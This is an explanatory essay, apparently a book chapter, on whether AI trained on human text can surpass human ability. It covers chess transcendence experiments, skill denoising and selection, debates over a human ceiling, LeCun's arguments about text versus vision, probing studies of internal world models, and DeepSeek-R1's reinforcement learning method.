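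This account is plausible, but the measurement covers only openings, early middlegames and endgames, because other positions are too rare to compare. The 1000 and 1300 networks also both ended up near 1500, which may be as well as a network this small can play without seeing the board. Training a much larger network on the 1500-rated games would help distinguish the two explanations.

Either way, the result is modest. The 1000 network still had only about a 40% chance of beating Stockfish's weakest setting, while programs that learn by playing against themselves are far better than any human. Zhang and colleagues expected people to cite their work in arguments about superintelligence, and warned that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

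### Two more ways to surpass the sources

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calls the voting effect "skill denoising" and adds two other ways a model can outperform the people it learned from. In skill selection, the model learns whom to copy on which subject, and in skill generalisation, it combines what different people know.

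They tested all three in an invented world, so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They replaced the names in a real database of facts with fictional ones, which produced about 25,000 people, places and other things connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with an incomplete or partly wrong version of these facts, wrote short paragraphs about them. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and asked them to complete facts from the true version.

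In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, trained on the writing of 100 such experts, got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature zero. It could do this because, on a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the truth while the other 80 are spread across many wrong answers. At temperature 1 the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

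Skill selection can correct a misconception that most people share, if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 60%. Now suppose the lawyer wrote 80% of the legal text, the doctor wrote 80% of the medical text, and each wrote the remaining 20% in the other's field. A model that imitates them in proportion to how much each wrote on a subject would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, beating both even at temperature 1. The theorem about averages doesn't apply, because the two don't contribute equally to every question.

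In Abreu and colleagues' version, the experts knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about topics they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

Skill generalisation is harder because no expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know who wrote a film and another which award that writer won, but neither would know which award the film's writer won. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the individual facts and on 80,000 chained questions that a single expert could answer. It learned the individual facts almost perfectly. On chained questions that needed two experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a shortcut that ignores the chain. Rewording the training paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate person before answering raised it to over 60%, though this partly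 avoids the difficulty, since some expert knows the answer to each step.

Abreu and colleagues show theoretically that a learner which always prefers the simplest solution should learn to chain facts once there are enough examples, because memorising 80,000 chained answers takes more storage than remembering 54,500 facts and one rule for combining them. The trained model still failed on about two thirds of the questions, so training doesn't favour simple solutions as reliably as the theory assumes.

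These routes differ in how much they could improve a model. Denoising takes a model up to the level its sources would reach without their random mistakes. In the chess experiment, this raised ratings by hundreds of points for the weakest group and by no measurable amount for the strongest. Selection could produce a model that knows every subject as well as its specialists do. No person comes close to that, so the model would have superhuman breadth, but it wouldn't tell specialists anything new about their own fields.

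Generalisation has no obvious limit. A great deal of mathematics follows from a few pages of axioms, so a system that could combine known facts indefinitely would go far beyond what anyone has worked out. A qualitatively better mind would need to generalise in this way, but the experiment found the weakest effect here, with chains only two facts long. Abreu and colleagues add that their scheme doesn't cover "skill discovery".

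### The case for a human ceiling

Many people who believe in a ceiling accept that models can surpass individuals but doubt they can do so by much. Körber, Wehrli and Irrgang (2024), in *How to Measure the Intelligence of Large Language Models?*, separate quantitative intelligence (how much a model knows and can draw on) from qualitative intelligence (how well it reasons about things it hasn't met before). They imagine a model trained to predict every text ever written and every thought anyone has ever had. It would hold all human knowledge and might outsmart everyone who ever lived. But they argue that its qualitative advantage would still be "on a comparable scale", because everything it learned came from human thought. They say a perfect model of songbirds' language would similarly have difficulty explaining relativity.

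The comparison is weaker than it looks, because birdsong contains almost nothing about physics, while human writing contains star catalogues, laboratory results and several thousand explanations of relativity. The argument also seems to imply that Einstein could not have gone beyond what he was taught, since his books and teachers also conveyed human thought. Unlike a text-only model, physicists can check their ideas against the world. That is a good reason to expect a limit, but the limit would disappear if someone gave the model a laboratory. Körber and colleagues do restrict their conclusion to current ways of training.

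The 2023 blog post *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* gives a more detailed argument ("FOOM" is slang for an AI improving itself at runaway speed). Language models learn to imitate the kinds of author in their training data, and there is no text by anyone with an IQ of 1,000. To imitate such an author, a model would have to extrapolate from the cleverest people who do write. The post's guess is that this could work up to an IQ of 180, maybe 200 and perhaps 220, with 240 as a generous estimate.

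The post stops there because some consequences of greater intelligence are much easier to predict than others. We can easily imagine a cleverer person solving familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. We have more trouble guessing which problems they could solve that nobody else can, and even more trouble guessing what they would achieve after growing up among equals and learning from generations of equally clever teachers. The post points out that film-makers can't write convincing geniuses even when they have real ones to study.

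According to the post, developers who wanted to go further would have to get these IQ-240 models to write a new internet and train the next generation on it. If a model 2.4 times as clever needs 2.4 times the computation to run, and its successor needs 2.4 times as much text, then writing the new internet takes about 5.8 times as much computation as writing one at the ordinary human level. The computation required grows again with every generation.

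These figures are very rough. IQ scores rank people against each other, so 240 doesn't mean 2.4 times as intelligent as 100, and, as noted in the post, IQs this high may not mean much. The point about missing examples doesn't depend on the numbers. But it applies to imitation, and a postscript makes an exception for mathematics and perhaps programming, where a computer can check the answers. A model can then generate its own training material and keep only what is correct, so AI mathematicians with an IQ of 1,000 might arrive long before AI scientists of the same level.

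### The case against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, thinks the idea of a ceiling comes from confusing writing text with predicting it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives the example of a hash function, a procedure that quickly turns any text into a short string of gibberish. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the gibberish.

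Predicting a text perfectly can take far more ability than its writer had. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the text that produced it. Anyone could write this page by choosing texts, running the hash function on them and putting the results first. A model reading from left to right sees each hash before its text and has to predict the text, which may require breaking the hash function. Multiplying primes creates a similar problem. A writer can easily multiply 89 by 97 and write "8,633 = 89 × 97", but someone who has read only "8,633 =" has to find the factors. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

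Less artificial text has this property too. A scientist writes down an experimental result after seeing it, while the model has to predict it from the description of the method. An author may spend an afternoon on a paragraph that the model must predict one word at a time, with a fixed amount of computation per word. Even *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* accepts that a large enough model would learn to write, in one pass, text that takes groups of people many drafts.

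Yudkowsky also argues that one can predict mistakes without being prone to them. An actress can know someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage without being as error-prone herself. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found something like this in Maia-2, a chess model that predicts what a human of a given rating would play. They collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders when told to play like a weak player and finds the best move when told to play like a strong one. Using a simple test, they could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, inside the network with about 96% accuracy, whichever rating Maia-2 was imitating.

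Jiao and colleagues also showed that this knowledge could improve the model's play. They retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2's internal state evidently contained information about the threats even when it played blunders. However, the model had also learned from strong players, and the test used only positions that it could already solve when imitating them. The result therefore shows that a model imitating weak players can have more knowledge than it uses in its moves, but not that it has more than the strong players.

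Language models don't necessarily share human memory limits either. Readers stumble on the sentence "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, but Oh and Linzen report that language models have very little trouble with it. They suspect the models can track several interpretations at once.

*Simulators*, an essay by a writer known as janus, makes a broader version of the argument. *The Limit of Language Models* quotes its central claim that the limit on what can be learned from a dataset is everything the texts together imply about the world, not the ability of the most capable author. For example, two measurements in unrelated journals may imply a law that neither author knew, and a model that learned the law would predict both journals better.

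*The Limit of Language Models* concludes from this that text prediction could in principle lead to superintelligence. It also lists some reasons for doubt. People have never written down much of what they know how to do, existing text may fit many possible worlds besides ours, and a limit that exists in principle may be out of reach in practice.

### What the objective rewards and what a network learns

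That last doubt is the most serious reply to Yudkowsky, and several people raised it in the comments on the post. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so the game is in a sense harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a trained network would just win a third of its games. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit added that people would also gain from predicting lottery numbers, but we can't infer anything about their abilities from that.

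In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky answered that he wrote the post to argue against a narrower belief, that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Kulveit agreed that this belief is wrong. The hash example is enough to refute it, but it is a poor guide to what models will learn, because each small adjustment in training has to improve the predictions. A network that gets slightly better at breaking a hash function still predicts the text wrong, so training doesn't reinforce the improvement.

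The astronomer's notebook in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* is a more persuasive example than the hashes, because a slightly better estimate of where Mars will be gives a slightly lower loss. The astronomer was Tycho Brahe, whose records helped Johannes Kepler discover that planets move in ellipses, and Kepler's work helped Isaac Newton discover gravity.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a version of the notebook example. They simulated planets moving around many different suns and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. To find out whether it had learned about gravity, they gave it a little further training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet at each point. A model that had learned Newton's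 laws should have picked this up from a few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described those forces, the result made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used.

The model had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, but had not found Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates the cause, notes that the failure occurred even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of orbits. More training of the same kind might not help, because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. Each planet therefore follows a fixed ellipse, and anyone who knows the ellipses can predict all the data without considering force. Real planets disturb each other slightly, and a network trained to predict those disturbances would benefit more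 from learning about gravity. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without understanding, but weaker evidence that learning to predict can't produce understanding.

The failure also doesn't seem to be built into transformers. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes a task in which the training data never contains the rule the network needs, and any method that only blends known examples must score exactly 0%. A small two-layer transformer scored up to 100%. This refutes the claim that such networks can only interpolate between things they have seen. The paper notes that this doesn't show that any particular language model goes beyond interpolation, or that larger ones will keep improving without limit.

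The reply shows that we can't infer that a model will become superhuman just because its training objective would reward it for doing so. But it doesn't prove that the ceiling exists either. Where the theorem about averages doesn't apply, how far a model gets depends on whether each small step towards a deeper understanding improves its predictions, and whether a shortcut would improve them just as much. Nobody has measured either of these for most of what people write about.

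Christiano proposed a test of how much a model still depends on the people it copies. The model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly, then predicts what a person would write while reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives a better forecast, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing useful human steps of thought. By that standard, the models of Abreu and colleagues still depended on such steps, since they did much better on chained questions when they wrote out the intermediate answer, although writing it out also gave them more computation. Christiano expected that with enough training a model would become smart in order to predict people and would hardly need their steps. He also expected AI to transform the world well before that point.

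## GPT-4 with and without images, and what text leaves out

GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, can take in pictures as well as text. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the model's scores on exams written for people, alongside those of a version labelled "no vision". Comparing the two is close to a direct test of step 2 of the inference, which assumes that text-only models were held back by the inputs they lacked. The scores of GPT-3.5, the older model behind the first ChatGPT, help show how large any difference is.

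| Exam (maximum score) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4, no vision | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law schools (180) | 149 | 161 | 163 |
| SAT Math (800) | 590 | 690 | 700 |
| GRE Quantitative (170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| GRE Verbal (170) | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| AP Calculus BC (5) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| AP Physics 2 (5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round (60) | 24 | 38 | 36 |
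| AMC 10, school mathematics contest (150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12, for older pupils (150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |

On SAT Math, GPT-4 without vision scored 100 points higher than GPT-3.5, and vision added another 10. Vision helped most on GRE Quantitative, where it raised GPT-4 from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th. On the chemistry exam and the AMC 10, GPT-4 did slightly worse with vision.

Many of these differences are small enough to be luck. A correct answer on the AMC contests earns six points, so the gap is one question on the AMC 10 and two on the AMC 12. OpenAI converted GRE results with the formula 130 + 40 × (share correct), so four points on GRE Verbal means ten percentage points more correct answers. That exam tests vocabulary and reading, so pictures probably don't explain the gap. OpenAI also discovered afterwards that it had extracted the answers to some exams, including the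 GRE, slightly differently for the two versions, though it thought this made little difference.

Other scores match because of how OpenAI ran the exams. For questions with written answers, staff described any diagrams in words, ran GPT-4 once and counted the result for both versions. Some multiple-choice exams had no pictures. In the others, the no-vision version got a placeholder with a meaningless file name for each picture. On AP Statistics, a common wrong answer was that no graph had been provided. Even a brilliant statistician would have needed the graph, so part of the benefit of vision was being able to see the whole question.

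A bigger problem with treating this as an experiment on senses is that OpenAI kept its training method secret, and the no-vision version may have been the same network with the exam's pictures withheld. If so, the difference in scores shows how much it helped to see the diagrams during the exam, but not whether learning from millions of pictures had made GPT-4 better at thinking.

*Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023) adds a third condition, in which written captions replace the pictures. In mathematics, where 43% of the questions need an image, GPT-4 scored 54.55% on the 2023 exam with neither pictures nor captions, 65.91% with pictures and 75% with captions. These percentages fit a total of 44 questions, so the gap between captions and pictures would be four questions. On the 2022 exam, GPT-4 scored 61.36% with either one. The information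 in the pictures helped GPT-4, and it used that information at least as well in words.

Exams also suit a system that can't see, because people write them to be answered on paper. The SAT doesn't test whether someone can repair a car, untie a knot or prepare food, all of which an essay in The Gradient argues a general intelligence must be able to do. The essay also argues that developers won't build one by joining separate senses together.

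### The octopus

The best-known argument that text can't be enough appeared three years before GPT-4, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. It grew out of a long Twitter quarrel in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute. Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is superb at spotting patterns, and eventually it can predict how one of the islanders would reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

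The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by with praise, though it has no idea what a coconut is. Then she writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus fails because it has never connected any word to a thing.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system given only the expressions has no way of working out what speakers intend to communicate. This claim is partly about how to define "meaning", and no exam score could refute it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, which a text-only model could learn. For example, we understand the term "prime number"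 even though we can't see or touch one.

The octopus story also implies a prediction about behaviour, which matters more for how capable a system could become. Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2 and got nonsense. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced a few weeks before the paper's conference, could add two-digit numbers. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. Their training text includes many survival manuals, whereas the octopus could learn only from two people's conversations.

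Models can interpret a phrase without having seen many examples in print, as they may have with bears. Bonial and colleagues, who are not enthusiastic about machine reasoning, describe an experiment in which researchers told models that "winking at pringles", a phrase that had never been in print, means indulging in frivolity. From that one definition, the models could interpret new uses of the phrase, which they had learned only from its relation to other words.

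### A centimetre-thick mirror

In their 2022 essay *AI and the limits of language*, Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argue that the limit is language itself, which holds only a small part of what people know. Browning is a philosopher, and LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. They grant that language models have "some genuine understanding", because a model can't regularly predict the answers to puzzles or the explanations of jokes without acquiring some skill at them.

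They point out that every way of representing things leaves something out. A musical score differs from a recording, and both differ from being able to play the piece. Language works well for describing separate objects and their relations, but poorly for irregular shapes, the motion of a complicated machine, or the movements needed to surf a wave. People can communicate in it because listeners use what they already know about the world to fill in the rest. For example, a listener can tell that the pen in "The box was in the pen" is an enclosure because a box is too big to fit in a writing pen. They conclude that a language model's knowledge is broad but shallow, and that a system that learns from language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it trained.

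Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that the models could explain long division but not do it, and could remember only about a paragraph. Models can now do long division and work with whole books at once. The surfing example has held up much better. This difference suggests that the limits of language are real but mostly affect physical skill, and that the argument gives less reason to expect a limit in mathematics or law.

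### LeCun's sum

LeCun also makes the argument with numbers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he compares the text used to train a large model with what a four-year-old has seen. The text is about 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. Someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it all.

For the child, LeCun takes 16,000 waking hours and an optic nerve rate of about 20 million bytes a second. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, breaks that rate down into a million nerve fibres per eye, two eyes, and ten bytes per fibre per second. Then

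16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes,

which is more than 50 times the text. LeCun concludes that most of what we know comes from observing and interacting with the world.

By July 2026 his estimates had changed. At a conference in Paris, he said that all the text on the internet came to roughly 10^14 bytes and the child's visual input to about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

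| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 × 10^13 bytes | 10^14 bytes |
| Child's vision by age four | about 10^15 bytes | about 10^14 bytes |
| Vision divided by text | about 50 | about 1 |

The revised comparison has five times as much text and a tenth as much visual data for the child. With the same waking hours, the new visual figure implies about 1.7 million bytes a second, which is probably a better estimate. A LessWrong post on the 2024 interview, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had already objected that the optic nerve's true rate might be ten times lower than the earlier figure. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. At that rate, two eyes would deliver 1.4 × 10^14 bytes in 16,000 hours.

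So the child no longer has a lead, yet LeCun draws the same conclusion as before, which suggests that his conclusion didn't depend much on the ratio. Even an agreed ratio would be a poor guide, because bytes measure how much data arrives, not how much anyone can learn from it. A television showing static delivers a huge number of unpredictable bytes and teaches the viewer nothing. In the interview, Fridman objected that language is already highly compressed. A sentence such as "willow bark reduces fever" can hold the result of whole experiments, which nobody could learn by looking at willows. LeCun answered that the environment is much richer than what language can express. He has also argued that the redundancy of video is an advantage, since a learner needs repetition to find patterns. He may be right about that, but the comparison then requires an estimate of how many redundant bytes of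 video teach as much as one byte of text, and his calculation assumes one. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained models from scratch on text, images and video, and found that vision needs much more data than language does.

Blind people are a stronger objection. A commenter on the LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. A child born blind gets none of the 10^14 bytes and grows up to reason as well as anyone else. Blind adults also know a good deal about seeing. Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2019 that people blind from birth judged the differences between verbs such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted people did.

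The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes that Helen Keller, the deafblind American writer, is still cited in these debates as evidence that language is the best route to intelligence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she always had touch, smell and a body to move about in. Her teacher got the idea of words across by spelling "water" into one hand while water ran over the other. Blind and deafblind people show that a mind can do without most of the sensory data in LeCun's calculation, but not that it can do without all contact with the world.

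Sight can't be the main reason that children need so many fewer words than language models do, although someone could use the sum to argue that it is. Blind children also learn to talk from millions of words, not trillions. Vision clearly helps with nouns, and seeing a dog may make the word "dog" much easier to learn. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera on a small boy's head, paired with transcripts of what people around him said. The model learned to match many words to pictures and came close to two models that had learned from vastly more language.

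### The phone on the table

In January 2022, LeCun argued that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn from text that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. Everyone knows this, but he believed that no text in the world explained it.

This was reasonable to believe in 2022. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 passed 45% of 157 common-sense tests in 2020 and 50% of a set of 80 in June 2022. In one test, six frogs are on a log, then two leave and three more join. GPT-3 correctly counted seven frogs in 2020 but counted five in 2022.

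Within about a year of LeCun's prediction, ChatGPT and then GPT-4 were answering the table question correctly. Models also answer correctly when the table is replaced by a sledge and the phone by a sleeping cat, so the prediction still fails even though GPT-4 could in principle have been trained on the interview, which was already online. LeCun was probably right that hardly anyone writes down that objects move with tables. But people write about waiters carrying trays and coffee spilling when somebody bumps the desk, and a model can better predict what comes next in thousands of such passages if it learns what they have in common.

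LeCun has since left Meta to run AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build "world models", systems that predict the state of the world after a given action. In April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of the systems that act on a user's behalf can predict the results of their actions. He thinks that within five years we might, at best, be convinced that we are on a good path to human-level intelligence.

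LeCun's favourite evidence is now what machines can't do: work as domestic robots, drive themselves everywhere, or move around a house as well as a cat. A teenager, by contrast, learns to drive in about 20 hours. This is much better evidence than the table example, because describing a push and steering a car are different abilities, but it also supports a narrower claim. His remark about actions is difficult to reconcile with software agents that complete a work week's worth of programming, since an agent that could not predict the effects of its edits at all could hardly get that far. LeCun's record of predictions about the physical world is quite good if the phrase means moving things around in it.

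### What researchers have found inside

A network can answer a question correctly because it has memorised the answer, so some researchers look inside the network for a model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. It learned to propose legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%, although the lists did not describe the board.

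The researchers looked for the board using a probe, a second, much smaller network trained to read some fact from the first one's internal activity. The probe classified each square as empty, black or white. It was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the same method was applied to an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe would read one disc as having changed colour, and Othello-GPT's next moves changed to suit the altered board. This second test matters more because it shows that the network was using the information and that the information didn't come from the probe.

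Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves determines the board, while a newspaper leaves much of the state of the world undetermined. The model also needed 20 million games to learn rules that a child can pick up in an afternoon. And when Vafa and colleagues, who ran the experiment with simulated planets, trained Othello models to draw the board, some of the boards had mistakes but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The models had kept track of what they needed to predict the next move, and had tracked the rest less accurately.

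In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether an ordinary language model, Llama 2, contains a map of the world. They gave it the names of tens of thousands of places and fitted a linear formula that converted its internal activity into latitude and longitude. For places not used in the fitting, the formula explained about 90% of the variation in location worldwide, but only about a third within New York City. Information about which country each place is in would be enough to get most of the way to 90%. A similar formula recovered when historical figures had lived. Because Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the coordinates, their result shows that the model's activity can be matched to a map, but not that the model uses one.

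In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues studied what language models learn about seeing from text. In more than 100 experiments, they trained models on different mixtures of text and then connected each to a network that processes images. The ability to reason about pictures came mostly from text full of reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving as they added more. The models also needed text describing how things look, but only a little. Perception depended more on the image network and on the later training with pictures.

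Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales (2025) used a task that psychologists had thought required mental pictures. In a typical item, you imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, put a J underneath and say what it looks like (an umbrella). McCarty and Morales wrote dozens of new items and gave them in words to 100 people and several language models. The best models did better than the average person. LeCun had told Fridman that imagining a rotated water bottle has nothing to do with language. But the models in the study had also learned from images, so they may have been using something other than text.

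The clearest evidence of a gap comes from a 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. Some ratings were abstract, such as how emotional a word is, while others measured how much people experience a thing by smell, or through actions of the hand or foot. The models' ratings matched people's best on the abstract measures, less well on the senses and worst on movement. So text does leave something out, and it is roughly what Browning and LeCun expected. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on the visual ratings, so adding a sense seems to fill in the gap for that sense.

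### Language and thought in the brain

A different objection comes from neuroscience. In *Nature* in 2024, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued that language is mainly a tool for communication, not thought. Brain scans show that the areas that respond to language show little activity while people do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or work out what someone else believes. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do these things. Benjamin Riley, the founder of Cognitive Resonance, drew on this work in an essay for The Verge, which Landymore describes in *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*. Riley argued that if thinking is largely independent of language, we have little reason to expect better language models to match or surpass human intelligence.

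The neuroscience is solid, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The neuroscience is about which part of an adult brain does which job, whereas a language model only needs text to contain enough traces of thinking to learn from. A list of chess moves isn't thought either, and Zhang and colleagues' networks learned to play quite decent chess from such lists. Predicting the last line of a proof requires some mathematics, regardless of which part of the brain its author used.

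Training on text can also produce more than the equivalent of the brain's language areas. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the neuroscientists' method to search 18 language models for units that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Switching off a tiny fraction of these units badly damaged the models' language. In some of the models, they also found units that specialised in reasoning tasks or in thinking about other people's beliefs. The comparison with the brain is only an analogy, but we would not expect to find these specialised units in a network that could process language but not think.

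Language might also matter more for acquiring a way of thinking than for using it. Deaf children whose families don't sign are often late to understand that other people can have false beliefs, and they improve as they gain access to language. A stroke patient who has lost language but can still do algebra was taught it through language before the stroke.

In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, takes a position between Riley and the companies. He calls language a singular tool for human thinking, but he would combine it with probabilistic programs, which explicitly model how some part of the world works and can represent uncertainty.

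### Would another sense make a better thinker?

Othello-GPT, the maps and the table all strengthen the objection to step 2, which is that a camera would mostly repeat what a model had already learned from text. If LeCun is right that learning only from text was a terrible handicap, models may gain a lot from removing that handicap, but then text-only models understood less than their admirers thought.

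Treating intelligence as several abilities rather than one resolves this conflict. Text could be nearly enough for law and algebra but far from enough for plumbing. The GPT-4 scores, the word ratings and the lack of household robots all fit this explanation. If so, new senses would greatly widen what a system can do without making it much better at the tasks people usually base claims of superhuman intellect on.

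A direct test is to train two models on the same text, give one of them pictures and sound as well, and compare them on written problems. Alibaba's Qwen team came close to this in the technical report for Qwen3-Omni (2025), a model that handles text, images, audio and video. They compared models of the same size trained on the same text data. The team found that adding other media neither harmed nor measurably improved language ability, although text substantially improved performance on images and sound.

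In an apparent counterexample, NVIDIA reported in 2024 that one of its NVLM models scored 4.3 points higher on average in written mathematics and coding after training on images. But the same training included a lot of high-quality text and many mathematics problems with pictures, so the model may have improved because it trained on more mathematics.

LeCun has a fair reply to all of these results. He told Fridman that the usual way of adding vision is basically a hack that turns pictures into something like tokens and feeds them to a language model. He argued that such systems don't learn intuitive physics, so their failure to get cleverer shows little about what sight could do. The Brazilian captions support him to some extent, since a model that does better with a description than with the picture isn't processing the picture very well. AMI's method, JEPA, trains a network to predict an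 abstract summary of what comes next in a video and to ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact splash of a falling bottle. According to The Next Web, LeCun says that AMI's video models can already detect when something impossible happens on screen.

Babies also notice that in their first year. It is an achievement for a machine, and robots will need the ability, but it does little to show that video would improve a system's mathematics. Nobody has trained a model on a childhood's worth of video in LeCun's preferred way, given it the same text as a leading language model, and checked whether it writes better proofs. Until someone does, the case for intellect far above ours has to rest mainly on computing power and training methods, where gains are much easier to find.

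## Reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers

Since 2024, the biggest change in training methods has been reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026, starting with OpenAI's o1. Most companies keep the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method with its model R1 in January 2025.

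### How the training works

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with a base model of 671 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Guo and colleagues skipped the usual human demonstrations to see what trial and error could do alone, and called the result R1-Zero. Each round of training went like this:

1. The software picks 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic, that it can mark automatically.
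2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random.
3. A simple program marks them. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
4. The software works out how far each attempt's reward is above or below the average for that question.
5. It adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable.

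The size of the adjustment depends on

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four attempts succeed, each of them gets A = +1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. If only one succeeds, it gets +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every attempt is exactly average and the model learns nothing from the question.

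R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human entrant's score. Taking its most common answer from several attempts at each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers grew much longer during training because it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

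Training rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and correct formatting, not for checking its work. But the base model was already trained on plenty of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues note that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have learned to make better use of habits it had already picked up from text.

### What this does to the human ceiling

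The theorem from the chess experiments, that a perfect imitator can't beat the best of its sources, applies to models that learn by copying. R1-Zero's reward didn't depend on how closely its solutions resembled a person's, so a solution that passed the check got the same reward whether it came from a textbook or was one no person would have written. Guo and colleagues argue that human examples would have capped the model's performance, partly because people tend to leave out their checking and second thoughts when they write up an answer.

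This removes one argument for a human ceiling, but people still influence the result. They choose the questions, and the model's first attempts come from what it learned by reading. Jan Kulveit's objection to the hash example still applies in a new form. A model that gets closer to solving a problem, but never solves it, earns no reward for its progress.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, had none of these ties to human knowledge. It started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, played against itself, at first with random moves, and learned from the results. After a few hours of training it could beat the chess program Stockfish, which was already much stronger than any human. Silver and Sutton write that AlphaZero discovered new strategies that changed how people play chess and Go, and that its ability to improve with bigger networks,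 more games and more thinking time was "potentially unlimited".

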